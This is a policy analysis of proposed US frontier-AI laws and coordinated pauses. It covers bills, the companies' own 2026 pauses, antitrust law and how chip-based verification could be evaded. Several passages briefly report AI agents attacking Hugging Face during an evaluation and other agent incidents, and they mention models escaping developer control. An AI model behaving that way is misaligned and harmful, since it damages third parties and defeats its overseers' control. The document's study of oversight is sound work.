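- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Trahan's rewrite would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes.
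- **The Great American AI Act** would pay CAISSI to oversee licensed private auditors, whose recommendations developers could ignore.
- **The Beyer–Jacobs bill**, which the Republican Celeste Maloy also supports, would add incident reporting and liability to its government-assigned testers. Developers would be liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, with steeper penalties for wilful violations. States could set stricter rules.
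- **Senator Kelly's framework** would add liability to its published hazard levels, which Kornbluh compares to the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks would be liable for the results.

The Beyer–Jacobs bill would probably reduce the lag most for a single model, because testers would see it before broad internal use. Kelly's framework handles industry-wide changes better, since agencies could revise a hazard level without a new act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four proposals that reporters describe as giving the government a general power to stop deployment. A single statute could include all of these features.

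Anthropic has circulated its own narrower draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders much better than Anthropic was protected in June. It would also make an emergency stop depend on how fast officials could persuade a judge that something unprecedented was about to happen.

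Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published another framework. Under it, NIST would write standards covering loss of control, and independent auditors would check compliance before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted in October that she could chair the committee again if Democrats won the Senate, which they have since done.

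### The case against hurrying

A rule written in haste may be flawed and may last. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, excludes structured testing, so it arguably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. If Congress had already passed it, closing that gap would have required another act, again with 60 votes in the Senate and the president's approval. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) supports a federal framework only if it replaces state laws, because he considers a patchwork of rules costly and confusing. Several quickly written state laws could produce that patchwork.

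But waiting doesn't guarantee careful drafting either. Wiblin expects the next big push for legislation to follow a shocking incident, when the typical lawmaker in the debate will know less about AI and the public will want something simple. The policy scholar Ben Buchanan told Sanger and Volz that during exponential change "there are only two ways to respond: too early or too late", but an early rule can be useful without being complete. Haste is risky for technical thresholds, which are hard to get right and go out of date. It is much less risky for a duty to report incidents or admit inspectors, which lawmakers could draft now and improve later.

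Another objection is that existing law already applies. An injured person can sue a developer for negligence, and the standard of reasonable care rises as the industry learns more, without anyone writing a rule, which is an advantage over a fixed threshold. But a court usually acts after the harm, and the victim has to prove what the company knew and did. Damages are also a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed the company's entire value. The liability sections in the Beyer–Jacobs bill and Kelly's framework would strengthen this remedy, and Kornbluh suggests that breaking a safety rule could count as evidence of negligence. These changes would still do little to help an official who needs to stop an agent at short notice.

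The best reply to the lag argument is that a statute doesn't have to describe particular models. Congress could require that models stay under their developers' control, and have experts decide, and keep updating, what evidence of this is good enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations take part of this approach in a letter to Senate leaders. They ask Congress to empower the government to set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory, while letting states go further.

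*Loper Bright* doesn't prevent this, because the Court accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion. Congress would have to do so clearly, and could also exempt urgent updates from the full procedure. The experts would still need a reliable way to measure control, which testers don't yet have. The approach also depends on the people who check outcomes, so it would work poorly with CAISSI at its present size.

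### Deadlines with automatic defaults

When an agency misses a statutory deadline, the worst consequence is usually a lawsuit and a court order to act faster. Kornbluh proposes default rules that take effect automatically if the agency is late, as Congress once used for hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for treating waste before companies could bury it. Companies would have been barred from burying any waste that still lacked a standard by May 1990, but the agency finished in time.

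Without a default, a company that dislikes a coming rule gains from every month of argument, but a default stricter than the likely rule gives the company a reason to want the agency to finish. For frontier AI, Congress could give the agencies six months, as Kelly's framework does. If they missed the deadline, no developer could release a model above a certain level, or use it widely inside the company, until a government-assigned tester had examined it. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would still grow to 2.8 times its starting length in those six months, so the statute would need to repeat the deadline for updates.

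A deadline can force an agency to publish a rule but doesn't ensure that the rule is good. A federal appeals court later threw out parts of the hazardous-waste standards. An administration that opposed AI regulation could also meet the deadline with standards too weak to change anything. Congress could guard against this by writing minimum requirements into the statute and letting citizens or state attorneys general sue to enforce them. Kornbluh also recommends both measures.

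Lawmakers can also postpone rules they have already passed. The EU delayed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, which is the situation an automatic default is meant to handle. If the default would halt a popular product or a trillion-dollar company's next launch, Congress would face heavy pressure to postpone it too. A modest default, such as mandatory outside testing, is therefore more likely to survive than a complete ban on new models. It would also need enough testers, because a testing requirement would stop releases if none were available.

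## What a coordinated pause would involve

If a shortage of testers stopped every release, the country would have paused AI development by accident. Some researchers, company leaders and members of Congress want a deliberate stop, on terms that everyone knows in advance. A coordinated pause is a temporary stop to specified AI development work that several developers or countries observe under shared conditions. Anyone who proposes one has to settle six things:

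1. Which activity stops, such as training larger models or letting AI agents do AI research.
2. What triggers the stop, which could be a date, a test result or an incident.
3. Who takes part.
4. How long the stop lasts.
5. How the parties check that everyone has stopped.
6. What has to happen before work restarts.

A pause on training could leave existing products in use, because running a finished model doesn't require training a new one. People could keep using ChatGPT, and OpenAI could keep fixing security flaws in the software around it. The export order of June 2026 did nearly the opposite, taking Anthropic's models away from the public but apparently letting the company's American employees continue working with them.

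Pacing slows development without stopping it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", says most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). That rate would be a slowdown if AI systems are about to speed up AI research enormously.

A company can delay its own work without anyone's agreement, but its rivals can carry on. A permanent ban sets no conditions for restarting, so developers could not earn permission to continue.

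### The proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the best-known call for a pause in a March 2023 letter. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The pause would apply to training any system more powerful than GPT-4. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but didn't explain how to verify it.

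The letter might have changed little even if OpenAI had agreed to it. Sam Altman told the Senate that May that the company had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares using them for that research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

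Later in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more flexible scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers, once told of the result, would pause related work too. They would then study the ability, add safeguards, and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this: public pressure, a formal agreement between developers, a common auditor, or a legal requirement.

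A pause triggered by a failed test would stop work only when there is a specific reason to, but it would share the problems of testing. UK AISI and OpenAI ranked the same two models in opposite orders, so developers could easily disagree about whether a model had failed. A company would also have less reason to look hard for a dangerous ability if finding one stopped its own work.

OpenAI's leaders want limits on capability itself. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this proposal in an essay on November 30. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*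 (2026) reports that they argued even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it became too much smarter than people. They would raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both progressives, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

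Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. But he wants a law requiring developers to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

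The table compares these five proposals.

| | 2023 letter | Alaga and Schuett | 60- to 90-day wait | OpenAI's limits | Sanders–Casar pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Work related to a dangerous ability | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | Going past a shared capability limit | Advanced AI development |
| Trigger | None; starts at once | A failed evaluation | A developer finishes such a model | A model reaches the limit | The bill becomes law |
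| Parties | All AI labs | Participating developers, or all if the law requires it | Frontier developers, by law | Frontier developers, by agreement | Developers under US law |
| Duration | At least six months | Open-ended | 60 to 90 days, extendable | Open-ended | Open-ended |
| Checking | No method given | Evaluations, perhaps by a common auditor | Embedded evaluators and audits | Nobody assigned | New federal department |
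| Restart | No firm condition | Safety thresholds met | The wait ends | Monitoring milestone met | Rules and reviews in place |

A pause of fixed length is easy to plan for but may end before anyone has solved the problem. A pause that lasts until developers meet a condition avoids this, but its length depends on who decides that they have met it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a president could prolong the pause by leaving the new department unstaffed, or end it early by approving weak rules.

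The bill's definition of superintelligence could determine whether it takes existing products away from the public, because the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could argue that some models already on sale meet this definition. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version, in which a system must exceed human performance across most domains.

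The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes thresholds at which research would shift direction. A shift towards safety could be productive if AI systems can do much of the work. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open safety problem by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. The experiment covered only one problem and two people, so it is weak evidence for planning a pause.

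### Measuring OpenAI's proposed limit

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. If the model gives the correct fragment a probability of *p*, the log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over text the model hasn't seen, so a lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct fragment a probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.70 means about 50%.

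This difference looks small but covers a lot of progress. OpenAI says that major hacking and mathematics abilities emerged below 0.8. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, but the company doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. That is a fairly good argument for agreeing on a limit before models reach this range.

But perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed nearly all the progress between them, which came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Scores also depend on the test text and on how each company divides it into fragments.

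Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on its internal code. Altman and Brockman's essay also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

### What a 60- to 90-day wait would do

Amodei's wait is narrower than the other stops. A developer could still sell its new model and continue its research with older ones. Companies wouldn't all stop at once, because each developer's wait would start when it finished a sufficiently capable model. The wait is still a pause on one activity under shared conditions, so he and supporters of a pause disagree mainly about how much should stop.

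The effect of a wait depends on how much a developer needs its newest model. Suppose it takes 120 days of work to get from one model to the next. If only the newest model can do the work, no progress is made during a 60-day wait, and the cycle stretches to 180 days. If older models can keep the work going at 75% of the normal speed, they complete 45 days' worth during the wait. The newest model then does the remaining 75 days' worth, so the cycle takes 135 days.

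| Length of wait | Cycle if only the newest model can do the work | Cycle if older models work at 75% speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 days |
| 14 days | 134 days | About 124 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 135 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | About 143 days |

The delay is *W*(1 − *s*), where *W* is the length of the wait and *s* is the speed of the work with older models divided by its speed with the newest. If each new model is much better at research than the last, *s* is low and the delay is longer. The rule would therefore slow development most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is roughly what Amodei wants. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the reaction to his essay.

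Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the rule in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates have very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

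That last assumption is generous, because Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company might split one large improvement into several small ones. To prevent that, a regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

The 60-day wait would also give examiners more time to test a model before it started influencing its successor. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. However, a wait that ends automatically doesn't help much if examiners find something alarming near the deadline. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, and would separately let the government block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

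Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants a full stop and considers this hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that models need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, in which case six waits would add at most 84 days. Lifland estimates that the experiment would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, but he still thinks it is useful as practice.

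### The companies' own pauses in 2026

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant for deployment, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. The pause didn't stop OpenAI from launching a flagship product, GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on September 3.

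The second pause was broader. In late September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI must have resumed at least some of this work by the start of December, when UK AISI reported testing the new GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for a security drive.

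Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from that month to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory in January.

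Anthropic continued much of its other work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects were still running, although the company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of one. Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before Amodei revealed the delay.

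Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", but Lifland calculates that they would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei is measuring the effect on Anthropic's competitive position. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose half of a three-month lead in six weeks. Lifland's figure is for the delay to AI progress, which is shorter because researchers can use those weeks to find better training methods. The model they start in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks his figure is slightly too low, but even a delay several times longer would be short.

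Rivals have mostly not followed OpenAI and Anthropic in slowing down. Google showed no visible slowdown after OpenAI's September pause, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Those releases came before Anthropic announced its own delay, and they don't show whether Google delayed any training. Meta did delay a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September, while Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

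These pauses are good evidence that a large AI company can stop important work for weeks and keep serving its customers, but much weaker evidence that companies would stop long enough to solve a hard safety problem. Each company chose for itself what to stop and when to restart.

### Why companies want their rivals to stop too

A company that pauses alone gives up part of its lead while its rivals go on building more dangerous models. If they all pause, their relative positions stay roughly the same. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

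The kind of agreement companies need depends on what each would do if it trusted the others to pause. If every company would rather pause than race as long as the others pause too, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and reliable information about what the others are doing might be enough. If each would rather race while the others pause, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement also needs penalties for cheating.

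Public statements mostly suggest an assurance game. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September essay. But supporting a hypothetical pause does not commit a company to anything, and a company about to overtake its rivals might change its mind. Zvi wants Amodei to say outright whether he would favour a full pause that included every relevant party.

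The companies' written policies have come to depend more on what competitors do. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of its models if they outpaced its safeguards, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

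Such clauses are understandable, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But under them, one reckless developer could weaken the promises of all the others, and each company's caution depends on its judgement of rivals whose work it mostly can't see.

A policy could use the same conditional form to make a pause more likely, by committing a company to stop if its main rivals do. OpenAI's *Our principles* comes fairly close to this. It says the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it doesn't specify what would start or end such a period.

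### Antitrust law

Companies that agreed to pause together might violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule against agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the motive. Courts judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition.

Public safety is a risky defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that a company can argue that an agreement helps competition but not that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies defending a pause on safety grounds would be making an argument close to the one the Court rejected.

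The government has also sued competitors for slowing technology down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. An AI pause would have a better purpose, since the carmakers were delaying something that protected the public, but the AI companies would also be agreeing not to outdo one another.

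The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. Publishing safety research or developing a common test is much safer than agreeing on release dates. A company can also decide on its own to pause and say so publicly, as Anthropic did. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's proposal carries more legal risk because, as Diario TI observes, it relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. The White House accord doesn't remove that risk because it is voluntary and can't exempt anyone from a statute.

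Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose. Nobody has used section 708 for an AI pause, and the administration would have to be willing to approve an agreement. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

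A statute requiring the pause would be more secure than a deal, because companies would be obeying a law. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to pace development now with "little setup time". That may be true of the practical arrangements, but Congress hasn't passed a law that would clearly authorise such a requirement.

### The costs of waiting

Delaying advanced AI could lead to more deaths if it would cure diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that everyone will die even if nobody builds superintelligence, and that people who are old or seriously ill can't wait long for it. He is responding to writers who warn that building it would kill everyone.

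To get a rough upper limit on the deaths a delay would cause, suppose advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so about 30 million people, or 0.4% of the world's population, would die during a six-month delay. The delay would then save more people now alive than it let die if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the chance by about 7.5 points. The real threshold is probably lower, since AI won't prevent every death at once and existing models could continue to help medical researchers during a pause.

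A short pause therefore looks worthwhile if it improves safety, but people disagree about how long that would take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models give researchers so much to study. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

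A pause might also protect the companies already in front. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a common complaint about regulatory capture against Amodei's plan, saying it would let incumbents with armies of lawyers write the rules. A pause limited to frontier work would restrain those incumbents first, and a smaller company could use the time to catch up. But it couldn't overtake the incumbents, which would keep their customers and revenue. This matters little over a few months, but a pause of several years could entrench the current leaders.

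The hardest drawback to avoid may be a rush when the pause ends. If developers kept buying chips fast enough to double their stock every six months, the first training run after a six-month pause could use twice as much computing power as the last one before it. Researchers would also have saved up ideas. Testers would then face a larger jump between models than without the pause. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that developers could also make up most of the lost time.

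Safety work done during the pause would still be useful, even if capabilities caught up completely. A pause that covered AI research as well as large training runs would leave fewer unused ideas for developers to apply all at once when it ended. Developers could also restart in steps, with new tests before each increase in computing power or capability, similar to the successive limits Pachocki wants. But a gradual restart would keep the restrictions in place for longer, giving a company that secretly ignores them more time to get ahead.

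## Checking and enforcing a pause across companies and countries

A company or government that secretly ignored a pause would have to avoid detection until its models surpassed its rivals'. Data centers are hard to hide, but what their chips are doing is much easier to disguise. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in June 2026, when it called for the option of a collective pause. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports its warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

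### What inspectors would have to detect

Inspectors would have to count the chips, find out what they are being used for, search for undeclared sites, and watch for research that reduces the number of chips developers need. The scale of frontier training makes the chips easier to count. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, 100,000 of them need 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that because of these demands, governments could probably find and monitor every relevant facility with little effect on consumer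 hardware.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre can switch from serving customers to training. But large-scale training leaves a pattern, because thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, whereas inference can run on small, separate groups. Inspectors could limit the data links between groups and check that nobody had added cables. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that such checks work only on chips that inspectors already know about. Companies would also worry about exposing trade secrets and customers' data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore calls for trusted but confidential ways to verify claims.

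Checking a pause is simpler within one country, where a government can send auditors and punish false statements. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay a runaway burst of AI-driven progress by a year. Auditors could measure the totals fairly easily, but they might struggle to classify the work, since an experiment can improve both safety and capability.

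### The hardwired pause

A working paper from October 2026 would make some of this checking unnecessary by changing the chips themselves. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions wrote it. Three of them, Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, set out the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. It has four parts:

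1. Chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models.
2. They produce inference-only chips instead, which run approved models quickly but aren't practical for training new ones.
3. Owners retire their old training chips as replacements arrive.
4. Scientists keep some training chips at internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that they declare and carry out openly.

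People could keep using existing models during such a pause. The three authors think it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

The case for controlling chip production is strong because a few governments could halt production of new training chips if they agreed to. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and a single German firm, Zeiss, makes the mirrors for those machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use.

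Early inference-only chips also exist. AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, a Canadian company that builds a trained model's weights permanently into a chip. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas's first product runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, at about 17,000 word fragments a second for each user. Taalas says this is 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published an independent test. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips.

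The chip's main commercial drawback is that it becomes obsolete along with its model. For this reason, analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many businesses will want one. A pause would make the chips more attractive, since no new frontier model would replace the old one. But a dangerous flaw in the weights would be hard to repair, because Taalas updates a model by changing two layers of the chip, which it can do only before the chip leaves the factory.

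The plan depends on the United States and China both wanting to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so. Governments also need a fairly complete census of existing training chips, strict monitoring of chip factories, and a way to stop the owners of approved models from exploiting what could become a monopoly. Fithian adds that the tools for verifying how people use old chips are still in development. Governments would need those tools most at the start, before inference-only chips were available in large numbers.

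### Old chips and secret state projects

Fithian argues that a census is realistic because chips are expensive and leave long paper trails. For example, an American business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will normally report the purchase to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. Paper trails are less helpful for tracking smuggled chips or a government's own purchases. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking chips after their sale is considerably harder than monitoring new production.

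A small error in the chip census could matter. If the world had ten million training-capable chips and the census missed 1%, the missing 100,000 would be enough for another training run on Astra's scale. They would be less dangerous if they were scattered, because one developer would have to collect most of them and power them for months without anyone noticing. A single government that hid 100,000 chips before the census would be a much bigger problem.

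Retiring the old chips would also be expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Owners could earn money from inference on their existing chips until replacements arrived, but they and their lenders would have good reason to ask for delays.

*How to Catch a GPU* judges it infeasible today for a government to build a secret chip factory, because the factories are so large and complex. China, which has tried hardest to bring the whole supply chain within its borders, can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components, according to Fithian. A government determined to cheat would do better to hide chips it already has, or to divert declared chips while pretending that they were serving customers. It could also split training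 between several smaller sites, each of which would be harder to spot, though communication between them would slow the work.

### Reinforcement learning on inference chips

Inference-only chips could also help someone train a model, because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the model's many attempts at a task. Ord (2025) warns in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of inference scaling on governance depend heavily on whether developers use the added inference to serve customers or to train models. Someone violating a pause could generate the attempts on legal inference chips and adjust the weights on a small hidden stock of training chips.

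How well this would work depends largely on the chip's design. A chip that could run any model would suit the cheat very well, because they could load the new weights after every round. If the chip ran only approved models, the attempts would keep coming from the old version. These would be useful as training data for a while, but less so as the new model diverged from the old one. Holliday says the chips could be restricted to approved models, and the working paper's plan looks much safer with that restriction.

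The Taalas chip has a model's weights built into the silicon, but it also has memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise the model. Someone evading a pause could train an adapter elsewhere and load it onto the chip, so regulators would have to approve adapters too.

Governments might also discover that an approved model is already dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governance would then have to focus on inference, and that restrictions on training would be less relevant. For instance, a pause on training would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in an evaluation.

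### More efficient algorithms

The hardest problem for a long pause is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. If the computing power required falls to a third each year, it will be one ninth of today's after two years and about 1/59,000 after ten. A run that takes *N* chips today would take *N*/*r*ᵗ chips after *t* years, where *r* is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The table applies this formula to a run that takes 100,000 chips today, assuming the run takes the same amount of time.

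| Yearly improvement | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 44,000 chips | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 1.8-fold | 31,000 | 5,300 | 280 |
| 3-fold | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |
| 5.3-fold | 3,600 | 24 | Less than 1 |

The two middle rows and the last one cover a well-known range from Epoch AI. In 2024, its researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

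Some published figures are far higher, but they track prices, which are a poor guide to how fast a pause would weaken. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding that the price of using a model of fixed ability fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score required. That fall partly reflects better hardware and changes in what companies charge. Developers can also spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, which wouldn't help someone with few training chips. The paper finds that after adjusting for hardware, the part of the fall that comes from better algorithms is close to the rate for pretraining.

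Anyone cheating on a pause would want a system better than Astra, and the extra computing power it would need offers some protection. If a dangerous successor needed 100 times as much computing power as Astra, and that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, it would take about 4.2 years to fall to what Astra needed. After ten years, the successor would need only about 170 chips, fewer than many universities own today, so controls on hardware alone could not hold for a decade at this rate.

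The pause would probably slow the improvement. Past gains came while AI companies were expanding their staff by roughly 140% a year and running huge numbers of experiments. Companies would have less reason to pay for either if they couldn't train a new frontier model. If the rate fell to 1.5-fold a year, a run like Astra's would still need about 1,700 chips after a decade, which inspectors would have some chance of finding. The claim of a decade or more is therefore plausible only if the pause also slows research.

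Checking research would be much more intrusive than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers running classifiers on all of a capable model's inputs and outputs to detect banned work. Inference needs relatively few chips, so regulators could be confident in this method only if they monitored virtually all relevant clusters. They could also review training data. Neither method would catch researchers working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, although the researchers would eventually need chips to test it.

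*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to pass the frozen frontier, and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

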